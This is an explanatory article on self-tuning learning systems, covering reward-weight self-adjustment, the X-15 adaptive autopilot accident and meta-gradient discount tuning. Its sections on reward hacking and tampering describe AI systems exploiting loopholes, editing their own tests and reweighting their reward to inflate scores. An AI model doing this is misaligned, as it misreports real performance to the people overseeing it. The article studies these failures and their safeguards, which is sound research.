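# Systems that tune their own settings by reward: self-modification, reward hacking and the case for limits

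## What it means for a system to tune its own settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns from a numerical score, called the reward. In each situation, the program takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that bring high rewards become more likely. Its rule for choosing actions is called the policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour in a given situation is determined by thousands to many billions of numbers called the behaviour parameters, written θ (theta).

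A much shorter list of numbers controls the learning itself. The learning rate sets how far one batch of experience moves θ. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts when it arrives later. If the reward has several parts, such as accuracy and brevity, a weight on each part sets its share of the total. Settings like these are called control parameters, written η (eta). An engineer normally picks them before training and then leaves them alone. A self-tuning system adjusts them as it learns, following a reward or error signal that it often helps produce. Some systems do this only during training. Others keep learning while people use them, from the data this use produces, which is called online adaptation.

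In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) call the settings hyperparameters and reserve the term "metaparameters" and the symbol η for those that the program tunes by gradient within a single training run. The wider sense of η, which covers any control parameter however it changes, is more useful for comparing systems as different as an autopilot and a chatbot.

### Two loops

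Both lists of numbers usually change by gradient steps. For each parameter, calculus gives the slope of the score, which is how fast the score would rise as that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step changes every parameter by its slope times a chosen step size, so parameters with a positive slope go up and those with a negative slope go down. Many small steps move towards a higher score, though not always the highest one available.

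A self-tuning system makes two such climbs. The inner loop updates θ under the current η. The outer loop, which is slower, updates η according to how well the inner loop did. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, write this as a problem within a problem. In slightly adapted notation:

choose η to maximise f(η, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that maximises J(θ; η).

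J is the total reward that the inner loop optimizes. The outer loop uses the outer objective, f, to evaluate changes to the settings. Real systems seldom run the inner loop to completion before updating the settings. In Zahavy and colleagues' scheme, the program takes a step in θ and then moves η along the meta-gradient. The meta-gradient is the derivative of f with respect to η, computed through that step.

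Parker-Holder and colleagues report that the most common choice of f is the original cumulative reward, f = J. This is fairly safe if η is a learning rate, because a learning rate is not part of the reward formula and can raise the total only by making the program better at earning reward. If η includes the weights inside the reward formula, the outer loop can raise its score by changing those weights, without making the program any better at its task.

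### Why engineers hand the settings over

Tuning by hand is slow and costly, and people get it wrong. Parker-Holder and colleagues cite experiments in which successful algorithms proved brittle under small changes in hyperparameters, implementation or even random seed. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, estimates that a typical applied project involves fifty or more decisions, and sometimes several hundred. He cites no survey for this estimate, but the decisions he lists (optimiser, batch size, learning-rate schedule, loss weights and so on) are ordinary ones.

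The best setting also changes while the program learns, a difficulty that more labour would not remove. A reinforcement learner generates its own training data by acting, so the data change whenever its policy changes. Parker-Holder and colleagues conclude that a setting may need very different values at different points in one run.

*LEAD* (2026), for example, concerns language models that learn to reason correctly in fewer words, under a reward with one weight for correctness and another for brevity. Any fixed pair of weights either forces answers to be short before the model can solve the problems, or makes too little use of the length signal once accuracy has levelled off. The brevity weight can also lose its effect, because the training method compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When every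 answer in the group is correct, only length differs, so the brevity weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Brevity then drives the update at full strength, whether the engineer set its weight to 0.5 or to 0.01.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, instead adjusted the weights during training. They trained language models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their rule gives an objective more weight when progress on it also helps the others and when its gradient is still large, a sign that much remains to learn. The weights started at a third each. The model quickly learned to be brief, so the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Under one common training algorithm, the best versions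 of the model averaged 650 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 831 to 861 with fixed weights, at equal or slightly higher accuracy. On some models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortening the answers reduced accuracy, and the method helped little.

### The reward is a stand-in

Tuning settings by reward is delicate because the reward doesn't measure exactly what the designers want. Often no signal measures this intended objective, so designers use a proxy reward, something measurable such as a thumbs-up, a unit test or a click. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy into kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's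 own training data, where the score tracks surface features and diverges from real quality. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Proxy drift is the growth of this divergence as a system adapts.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several mechanisms: exploiting errors in a learned reward model, fitting code to the visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the code runs, and skimping on qualities that nobody measures. On one benchmark for models with tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a sibling with additional reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. This comparison covers only one model family under one protocol, so it suggests but does not establish a link between the additional training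 and the exploitation of loopholes.

Reward tampering is a narrower idea. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines it as inappropriate influence on the program that computes the reward, the information that reaches that program, or the feedback that trains it. This definition excludes gaming a reward function without changing it. For example, a coding model that edits its tests is tampering with its reward, while one that writes special cases to pass the visible tests is hacking it. Wireheading is a name for the extreme form of tampering, in which the learner takes over the measuring process, as rats did in a 1950s experiment when they could press a button to stimulate their own brains. Writers use these terms loosely, and Wang and colleagues classify tampering as a kind of reward hacking.

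### Two weights and one step

Suppose a chatbot's reward has two parts, accuracy r₁ and engagement r₂, and the total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

Its replies currently earn r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.9. The designers let the system set the weights itself. To keep the weights positive and summing to one, the system stores a score for each, s₁ and s₂, and converts scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

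Both scores start at 0, so both weights start at 0.5, and R = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.750.

Now let the system raise R by gradient steps on the scores. A small rise in s₁ raises w₁ at the rate w₁(1 − w₁) and lowers w₂ at the rate w₁w₂. The effect on the total is

∂R/∂s₁ = w₁(1 − w₁)r₁ − w₁w₂r₂ = w₁(r₁ − R),

and the same algebra gives w₂(r₂ − R) for s₂. A component gains weight if it pays more than the current total and loses weight if it pays less. For accuracy the slope is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.75) = −0.075, and for engagement it is +0.075. One step of size 1 moves the scores to −0.075 and +0.075, which makes the weights about 0.46 and 0.54. R is now 0.761.

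The chatbot's answers have not changed. Accuracy is still 0.6 and engagement is still 0.9. R rose because the formula now gives more weight to engagement, which was already high, and nothing in the rule stops this shift. After ten steps, engagement has a weight of 0.79 and R is 0.837. After a hundred, the weight is 0.98 and R is 0.894.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed the same formula in its usual setting, where the weights are a policy's probabilities of choosing among actions with fixed payoffs. They proved that, with exact gradients and a suitably small step, the probability of the best-paying action tends to one, and the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. This is the desired result for a policy, but for reward weights it means that the system ends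 up judging itself almost entirely by the component on which it already scored highest. The weight moves to engagement only because engagement had the highest score. If accuracy had stood at 0.9 and engagement at 0.6, the weight would have moved to accuracy instead.

The system's behaviour soon changes too, because the inner loop trains under the new weights. Suppose a change of style lowers accuracy by 0.10 and raises engagement by 0.09. Under equal weights, it lowers R by 0.005, so training discourages it. After one outer step, the weights are 0.463 for accuracy and 0.537 for engagement, and the same change raises R by 0.002, so training encourages it.

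With a fixed outer objective, the same step does not raise the score. Suppose the system still sets w₁ and w₂ for training, but each change is judged by a formula it cannot alter, such as F = 0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂. The replies are the same before and after the step, so F stays at 0.750. New weights can raise F only if training with them produces a θ whose replies score higher. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes this structure, in which the outer loss depends on η through η's effect on the learned θ. Zahavy and colleagues build their program this way. It tunes its own discount factor and loss weights to minimise a loss whose settings the engineers have fixed.

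Fixed targets can do a similar job. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a compact judge model using a reward in which each component has a target, and the correction grows with how far the component falls short of it. If the chatbot had a target of 0.9 on both components, a rule of this kind would push weight towards accuracy, the opposite direction from before.

A fixed measure of success can still be wrong. In *One Step at a Time* (2021), the fixed settings of the outer loop represent "a good proxy of the agent's final objective", and a system can hack a proxy even if it can't change it. Fixing the measure removes only the easiest way to get a higher score, which is to change how the score is calculated.

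### How a system comes to write part of its own reward

The two-weight chatbot controls its own reward formula, but most real systems influence the signal that trains them in less obvious ways.

Part of that share comes from the system's own value estimates. Many systems estimate the total future reward to expect from a situation and use that estimate in their own training targets, which is called bootstrapping. The simplest target is r + γV, where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V is the system's estimate for the next situation. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and V = 10, the target is 10, and nine of those ten points come from the system's own estimate. Later rewards can correct V, but until they do, any error in V carries over into the target.

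The system also affects which data it collects and keeps. A recommender that mostly shows short videos will mostly collect reactions to short videos, and one that drops difficult examples from its records will raise its average score without changing the scoring formula. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis, which they do not claim to have confirmed, that social-media algorithms influence users' emotional state and so generate more likes.

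Sometimes a system influences its own reward as a by-product of how the software passes data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineering account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes software that gave the reward program only the model's text and the correct answer. The engineers had to extract the signals for grounding (whether evidence supports the answer), cost and redundancy from that text, so the reward depended on a transcript that the model had helped to write. The reward was a weighted sum, and each part counted whether or not the answer was right.

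Some systems grade themselves, such as language models that train on their own scores for their own answers. *MEMTIER* (2026), a paper on a memory system for long-running AI agents, describes a small example. The developers first trained a set of weights on a reward derived from the system's own attribution measure, without using any correct answers. They called this a "circular reward trap". It did no visible harm in a run of 15 episodes, mainly because the scores were so nearly uniform that the gradient was zero. They then switched to a reward of +1 for matching a known correct answer and −1 otherwise. This removed the circularity, but on a test of 500 questions the learned weights scored 0.382, the same as the defaults. The developers attributed the remaining problem to the architecture of the memory.

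Direct access to the reward function is the shortest way to higher reward. Everitt and colleagues observe that this function is typically just a program running on a nearby computer. Access alone does not produce tampering. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about a change, meaning the change is a means to reward, if the agent can cause the change and the change increases the reward it observes. The two-weight chatbot meets both conditions by design.

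### Four questions for any self-tuning system

The same four questions apply to an autopilot that adjusts its own gains and to a language model that trains on its own grades:

1. What does the system tune?
2. Which signal moves the tuning?
3. How much of that signal does the system control?
4. What could stop the loop, or hold it within bounds?

The two-weight chatbot tunes the weights in its reward, using the total reward R as its signal. It has complete control over how the components combine, but during the outer step it has no control over the components themselves. As described, it has no limit that would prevent it from putting all the weight on one component.

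The last answer is the easiest to change. A fixed outer objective would change it, and so would a minimum weight on accuracy. Lu and colleagues prove that a cruder method works for their own rule: if the step sizes shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, then, under standard assumptions, the ratio between any two weights stays bounded. The same method works for the chatbot. If each step is half the size of the one before, the steps add up to 2, which keeps the weight on engagement below 0.575 however long the loop runs. The weights still move in the same direction for the same bad reason, but only by a limited amount.

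## Adaptive flight control and the drift of self-adjusted gains

An autopilot measures how an aircraft is moving, compares this with how it should be moving, and deflects the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain sets how much deflection a given difference produces. A gain that works in thin air is too high for fast flight in thick air, where the same deflection turns the aircraft much harder.

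By the early 1950s, aircraft flew at such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that no fixed gain suited all of them. Hovakimyan's lecture slides on the history of the field list gain scheduling among the answers. In this method, engineers work out good gains beforehand for each flight condition, and the autopilot switches between them. Other engineers let the autopilot adjust the gain itself. One of the first methods for this was the MIT rule, named after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

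The rule needs a reference model, which is a formula for how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. Let e be the actual response minus the model's response, and let θ be the gain. The gain then changes at the rate

dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ,

where γ is a small positive number that the engineers choose in advance. The derivative ∂e/∂θ is the slope of e with respect to the gain. If e is positive and a higher gain would reduce it, the derivative is negative, the whole expression is positive, and the gain goes up. This is an ordinary gradient step that reduces ½e². The gain is a behaviour parameter, while γ is a control parameter and never moves.

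Unlike the two-weight chatbot, the autopilot cannot alter its yardstick, the reference model, so it can reduce e only by flying differently.

### How a small error moves the gain without limit

Suppose a steady gust pushes the nose of the aircraft with strength w, and the autopilot pushes back with strength θ times the deviation. The two balance when the deviation is w/θ. The pilot wants no motion, so the reference model's response is zero and e = w/θ. The derivative of e is −w/θ², and the rule becomes dθ/dt = γw²/θ³. Take w = 1, γ = 0.1, a starting gain of 1, and one step per second, with the aircraft settling between steps:

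1. The error is 1 and the derivative is −1, so the gain rises by 0.1, to 1.1.
2. The error is 0.91 and the derivative is −0.83, so the gain rises by 0.075, to 1.175.
3. The error is 0.85 and the derivative is −0.72, so the gain rises by 0.062, to 1.237.

The error and its derivative always have opposite signs, so every step raises the gain. The gain reaches 2 after about 37 steps, 4 after about 635 and 8 after about 10,200. Its growth slows but never stops, because the gust keeps blowing and no finite gain brings the error to zero.

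In this simplified aircraft, the rise in gain is harmless and even useful, because the error keeps shrinking. A real aircraft has a highest safe gain because its actuators take time to move. Above that gain, corrections come so late that each one overshoots by more than the last. The measured error can keep shrinking as the gain approaches this limit, so it can't be used to detect the danger.

When sensor noise makes the gain climb, the flying does not improve. Many later designs replace the derivative with a simpler quantity of the same sign, which in this example turns the rule into dθ/dt = γe². A square is never negative, so the gain never goes down. Noise that is too fast for the aircraft to follow keeps raising the gain, but the extra gain does not correct the error. Engineers call this parameter drift. It requires only a rule that keeps adding up small errors that no setting of the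 gain can remove, and it can happen without gaming or a change in the yardstick.

### The MH-96 and the X-15

Honeywell's MH-96, the best-known self-adjusting autopilot of the period, was designed to run at the highest workable gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), its gain rose to what NASA's engineers called the critical gain, the point at which the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillation at the expected frequency, a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference, and motors turned the gain down if the oscillation was too large and up if it was too small. The MH-96 had a reference model for the pilot's commands, but it adjusted its gain according to the size of the oscillation, not the gradient of an error as in the MIT rule.

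The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at more than six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet. NASA and the US Air Force had three, and only the third carried the MH-96, which flew 65 times starting in December 1961. The MH-96's designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and the system damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain systems on the other two. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

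Thompson and Welsh, however, report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the gain was seldom at its critical value, though the pilot usually noticed nothing. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some motion at the frequency the filter let through, and they drove the gain too low. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics, which hid the oscillation and let the gain climb past the critical value. NASA describes another upward error, caused by slack in the mechanical linkage. When the aircraft barely moved, the slack absorbed the small motions, so no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted up until a larger disturbance set off brief shaking.

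On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft on a high-altitude flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the events to the second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. Managers had not required environmental tests of this equipment. The arcing created electrical noise that lasted almost three minutes and repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gains down.

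This would have mattered little lower in the atmosphere, since the aircraft flew acceptably even at minimum gain. At high altitude, where the control surfaces have almost no air to work on, the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 armed these automatically when the average gain rose above 90% and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. As Thompson and Welsh explain, the low gains kept the automatic rockets off for nearly the whole ballistic part of the flight, and no cockpit light showed Adams that they were off.

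The aircraft drifted off its heading and was 15 degrees off at its peak of 266,000 feet. Adams switched to a separate stick that fired the rockets directly. He seems to have misread his attitude indicator, which he had set to a rarely used mode, and he turned the aircraft further the wrong way. It was soon descending sideways and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation hid the oscillation that would normally have reduced the gains, and all of them rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later, by Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation. The horizontal tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at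 their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The air was thickening, so the gain needed to fall, but the instability prevented the gain changer from reducing it. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke apart at 60,000 to 65,000 feet, and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

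Investigators disagree about how much each factor contributed to the crash. The accident board, as NASA summarises it, attributed the wrong heading to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and held that the electrical fault degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload. Barshi and colleagues consider the vertigo speculative and found no evidence that disorientation harmed his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on the arcing motor, and on ground controllers who saw signs of malfunction but kept telling him that he was in good shape. All of these accounts agree that the MH-96's oscillation finally broke the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh conclude that the loss had several causes but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have coped with such conditions.

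In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 on a computer in 2008. They modeled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its path near the peak, spun, and developed the oscillation in its gains. It did not reproduce the real aircraft's excessive wing-rocking on the way up, and it never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did.

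The simulation shows that a damaged control surface could have produced much of this sequence, but it is weaker evidence that one did. The flight recordings that Thompson and Welsh used show the noise acting through the gains and the disarmed rockets, with no loss of a tail surface.

### Rohrs's counterexample

The X-15 accident had so many causes that it did not show whether self-adjusting gains were unsafe in themselves. During the 1970s, theorists developed successors to the MIT rule and proved them stable, assuming that the designers' equations had the right form and that nothing disturbed the measurements. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when neither assumption quite holds.

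Their example became a standard benchmark. The designers believe that the plant, the system being controlled, is 2/(s + 1), where s stands for the rate of change. This is a simple lag of about one second. The reference model, 3/(s + 3), responds three times as fast. The real plant also has a factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229) for fast dynamics, such as an actuator's. For slow signals this factor is almost exactly 1, so a designer could easily leave it out.

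Its effect on the safe range of gains is large. Suppose the controller feeds back the output with gain θ. In the designers' model, a deviation dies away at the rate 1 + 2θ, so a higher gain always looks safer. With the extra factor, the behaviour depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ = 0.

Routh's criterion, a standard test for cubics, shows that deviations die away only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458θ, so the gain must stay below about 17.0. At that limit the system oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles a second.

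In some simulations, the command contained a sine wave at this frequency. The update rule relies on the designers' model, but the real plant responds to such a wave half a cycle late, so the rule moved the gain in the wrong direction. In others, the command was constant and a small sinusoidal disturbance affected the measured output. In these, the gain rose slowly, much as in the gust example, while the output stayed close to its target. Once the gain passed the limit, the oscillations grew without bound.

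Rohrs (1982) traced the failures to what he called an infinite-gain operator, which he found in every adaptive algorithm he examined. An operator has infinite gain if a bounded input can produce an unbounded output. For example, an update rule that sums squared errors has infinite gain because the sum grows without limit if even a tiny error persists. He concluded that none of these algorithms could be used with confidence in practice, because instability would set in "with a high probability".

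Simulations on a small invented plant can't establish a probability, and the sine-wave command used the plant's most dangerous frequency. The disturbance result is harder to dismiss, since real sensors always have some error. The journal's editor noted that the paper had prompted years of discussion among specialists, and he printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

### Four repairs and their costs

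The simplest repair is a dead zone, which stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the gain in the gust example stops at 4. If the threshold is larger than any error that disturbances alone can cause, the gain no longer drifts and every signal stays bounded. But the designers must know how large the disturbances can get, and the controller never corrects an error below the threshold. The basic proof also assumes that the plant has the form the designers expect.

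Leakage needs no such estimate of the disturbance. It adds a constant pull towards zero, or towards some other safe value:

dθ/dt = γ(−e · ∂e/∂θ − σθ).

With σ = 0.01, the gain in the gust example settles at about 3.2, where the upward push and the leak cancel. The leak continues to act when the gain is already right, so it leaves some error even on a calm day. It can also cause episodes called bursting in an aircraft that is unstable without its autopilot. When the flight is smooth and e is close to zero, the leak dominates and the gain sinks until the aircraft starts to diverge. The resulting error drives the gain back up, the flight becomes smooth, and the cycle repeats. One variant multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so that it fades when the error does, but this creates new resting points for the gain and makes the system harder to analyse.

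Projection confines the gain to a range that the engineers set in advance. If an update would take the gain outside that range, the controller cancels the part that crosses the boundary, so no disturbance can push the gain out. Inside the range, the rule works as before. A ceiling of 10 would have kept the gain in Rohrs's example well below 17. But the designers' model contained no upper limit, so they would have had to suspect the missing dynamics to know that they needed a ceiling and roughly where to set it.

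The MH-96 kept its gain between a fixed minimum and maximum, and the X-15 broke up with the pitch gain at or near the maximum. That value was suitable in thin air but far too high in thick air. Fixed limits protect an aircraft only if every gain within them is safe in every condition the aircraft will meet. Otherwise the limits have to change with speed and altitude, which brings back the scheduling that self-adjustment was supposed to replace.

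Engineers can also require the input to vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. If the pilot keeps moving the stick, a gain that is too high makes the aircraft respond faster than the reference model, and the resulting change in e brings the gain back down. With enough variation in the input and a model of the right form, the adjusted parameters converge to their correct values. The input varies little in steady flight, and the X-15's gains drifted upward during such periods. To add variation artificially, the controller must keep shaking the aircraft, which reduces comfort, burns fuel and shortens the life of the structure. The variation must also stay at frequencies where the model is accurate, whereas Rohrs's sine-wave command varied plenty but at the wrong frequency.

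None of these repairs deals directly with saturation, which played a large part in the X-15's last dive. Dydek and colleagues designed a replacement for the MH-96 to handle it. Their controller adds an adaptive correction to a schedule of fixed gains. Because the actuators' limits are known, it can calculate how much of the error comes from saturated control surfaces and adapt only to the rest. In their simulation, it recovered from the same 80% failure and completed the flight. They also claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that.

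### Present practice and the simple fallback

Certified aircraft still rely mainly on scheduled gains. Thompson and Welsh noted that some operational aircraft then had adaptive systems, but doubted that those aircraft needed them, since the X-15s with fixed-gain dampers had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. A fixed gain is also much easier to check. Engineers can test each entry in the schedule and measure how far it lies below the critical value. A common requirement is that the gain could double before the aircraft became unstable. The MH-96 kept this margin close to zero by design. With a self-adjusting gain, the margin depends on everything earlier in the flight, and testers cannot try every history.

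NASA has since flown a neural-network control system on a modified F-15. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated a more robust adaptive controller from the University of Illinois, which its designers meant to work on any aircraft with electronic controls. Results like these show that a particular design worked in the conditions the pilots tried, but certification demands more.

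Another approach is to pair the adaptive controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple, verified one. Engineers first work out the set of speeds, attitudes and rotation rates from which the simple controller can always recover. A monitor then checks the aircraft's state many times a second. The adaptive controller flies while the aircraft is well inside this set, and the monitor switches to the simple controller when the aircraft nears the edge. If the calculation is right and the switch comes in time, the aircraft stays safe whatever the adaptive gains have drifted to. Some performance is lost, because a cautious monitor will sometimes switch when nothing is wrong.

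The X-15 had the other parts of such an arrangement but no automatic switch. Adams could turn the MH-96 off, and Barshi and colleagues think the final oscillation would probably not have happened if he had done so when he took manual control. They conclude that he forgot while under an extremely high workload.

Automatic switching can also fail, as it did on the same flight. The MH-96 included a circuit that disconnected the yaw-rate gyroscope if its reading exceeded 20 degrees per second, on the assumption that such a reading meant the instrument was broken. Thompson and Welsh report that about ten seconds into the spin, the circuit disconnected a working gyroscope. The aircraft lost its yaw damping, and Adams had no indication of it.

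## An agent that tunes its own discount factor

The MIT rule changed how an aircraft flew but did not change the learning rule itself. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a program that tuned part of its own learning rule, the discount factor, as it learned to play video games. The discount factor is part of the formula that such a program maximises, so this case is closer to the two-weight chatbot than to the autopilot.

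### The discount factor and the bootstrapping parameter

A reinforcement learner tries to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards:

g = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. (In the MIT rule, γ stood for a step size.) A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and 0.6% at γ = 0.95. As a rule of thumb, the learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 20 at 0.95.

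Someone who wants the highest total score in a game has no reason to discount later rewards. But Xu and colleagues point out that a γ below 1 often gives better results, especially early in training. Distant rewards add noise, and a program that has just started training learns faster from rewards in the next few moves. A γ that is too low gives later rewards too little weight, so some engineers started with γ = 0 and raised it once the program had learned something. The γ that helps learning therefore differs from the one that describes the goal, and it changes during training.

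A program can't safely judge its discount factor, γ, by a return that is calculated using γ. Suppose the program earns one point on every step, forever. Its return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the return by five without changing how the program plays, just as the chatbot raised its total by reweighting it.

The bootstrapping parameter λ (lambda) sets how far the return relies on the program's own estimates:

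g = R + γ[(1 − λ)v + λg₊]

Here R is the next reward, v is the program's estimate of the return from the next situation, and g₊ is the return from that situation, computed with the same formula. If γ = 0.9, R = 1, v = 10 and g₊ = 6, then setting λ = 0 gives a return of 10, which is the bootstrapped target r + γV described earlier. With λ = 1, the estimate drops out and the return is 6.4. With λ = 0.5, it is 8.2. Raising λ reduces the error from wrong estimates but makes the return vary more from one attempt to the next, because it depends more on the rewards actually received.

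### Deriving the meta-gradient

Here η consists of γ and λ. The inner loop changes the behaviour parameters by

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η),

where τ is a short stretch of experience and f is the learning rule. (In the two-loop formula earlier, f was the outer objective, which Xu and colleagues write as J′.)

The learning rule is an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a network that estimates the return. The rule makes an action more likely if it brought a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if it brought a lower one. It also moves the critic's estimate towards the observed return, and it adds a small bonus for unpredictable play so that the program keeps trying new moves. The function f depends on the settings γ and λ because they define the return.

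The outer loop then scores the new parameters θ′ on different experience, τ′, with the outer objective J′(τ′, θ′, η′). Here η′ consists of a reference discount factor γ′ and a reference λ′, which the engineers choose and the program never changes. Because η′ is fixed, tuning can improve J′ only by producing a better θ′, as with the chatbot's fixed formula F. Xu and colleagues picked reasonable values for η′.

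Since η affects J′ only through θ′, the chain rule gives

∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη).

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient. The second is harder, because η influenced θ′ in the latest update and also in every update before it:

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dη) + ∂f/∂η,

where I is the identity matrix. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix ∂f/∂θ has a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues leave it out and keep a running total, called a trace:

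z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η.

The decay μ, between 0 and 1, makes old contributions fade. This also suits the fact that η keeps moving, whereas the exact formula assumes that it stands still. With μ = 0, which they used in all their Atari runs, the trace covers only the latest update. The last step moves the settings:

η ← η + β(∂J′/∂θ′)z′,

where β is a small step size. The plus sign is for a J′ that measures reward. If J′ measures error, the sign is minus.

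A program with a single parameter shows the whole sequence. Let θ be its estimate of the return from one situation, after which it always receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation worth 10. Start with θ = 5, γ = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1:

1. The target is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, so θ′ = 5 + 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 5.4.
2. A small rise in γ raises the target ten times as much and θ′ a tenth of that, so dθ′/dγ = 1.
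3. On the next visit, the reference γ′ = 1 gives a target of 11. The estimate is 5.6 too low, and the squared error falls at a rate of 2 × 5.6 = 11.2 as θ′ rises.
4. The error therefore also falls at a rate of 11.2 as γ rises. With β = 0.001, γ moves from 0.8 to 0.8112.

If the estimate had been above 11, the same rule would have lowered γ.

The agent tunes its discount factor within a single run, whereas population-based tuning trains many copies with different settings and keeps the best. The agent needs no extra experience for this, because each stretch of play can both train it and test an update made from another stretch.

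Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a chain of ten states. Half the steps gave a steady reward of 0.1, and the other half gave random noise averaging zero. Each state had its own γ. The method learned a high γ at the steady steps and a low one at the noisy steps, which cut the noise out of the return. The reference γ′ was 1 throughout, so the lower values served only to help learning.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

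The main test used 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames for each. Xu and colleagues added their outer loop to IMPALA, an actor-critic system from DeepMind that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. They scored each game on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's result is 100%, and took the median over the games. With "human starts", games begin from positions that people had reached, and with "no-op starts", they begin with a random number of idle moves, as in training.

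| What the program tuned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Each heading shows the fixed γ where the program did not tune it, and the reference γ′ where it did. Tuning both γ and λ added 30 to 81 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from tuning γ, since tuning λ alone changed little and lowered the score on no-op starts.

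Much still depends on people. In the top row, changing the fixed γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 added at least 65 points. A fair measure of self-tuning is its gain over that better fixed value, which is 81 points on human starts but only about 30 on no-op starts. The engineers also chose γ′, β and the other settings of the outer loop, using six of the same 57 games.

The critic learns to estimate returns under one γ, so its estimates go out of date when γ changes. Xu and colleagues therefore fed the current η into both the policy and the critic as an extra input. Without that input, the score on human starts fell to 183%, below the 211.9% of the program that tuned nothing.

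### Tuning more settings at once

Zahavy and colleagues extended the method from two settings to all the differentiable settings of the loss. The larger version of their program, STACX, has one main policy and two auxiliary ones that help train the shared part of the network. Each policy has six tunable settings, eighteen in all. The fixed outer loss penalizes changes to η that alter the policy too much. A squashing function keeps each setting within bounds.

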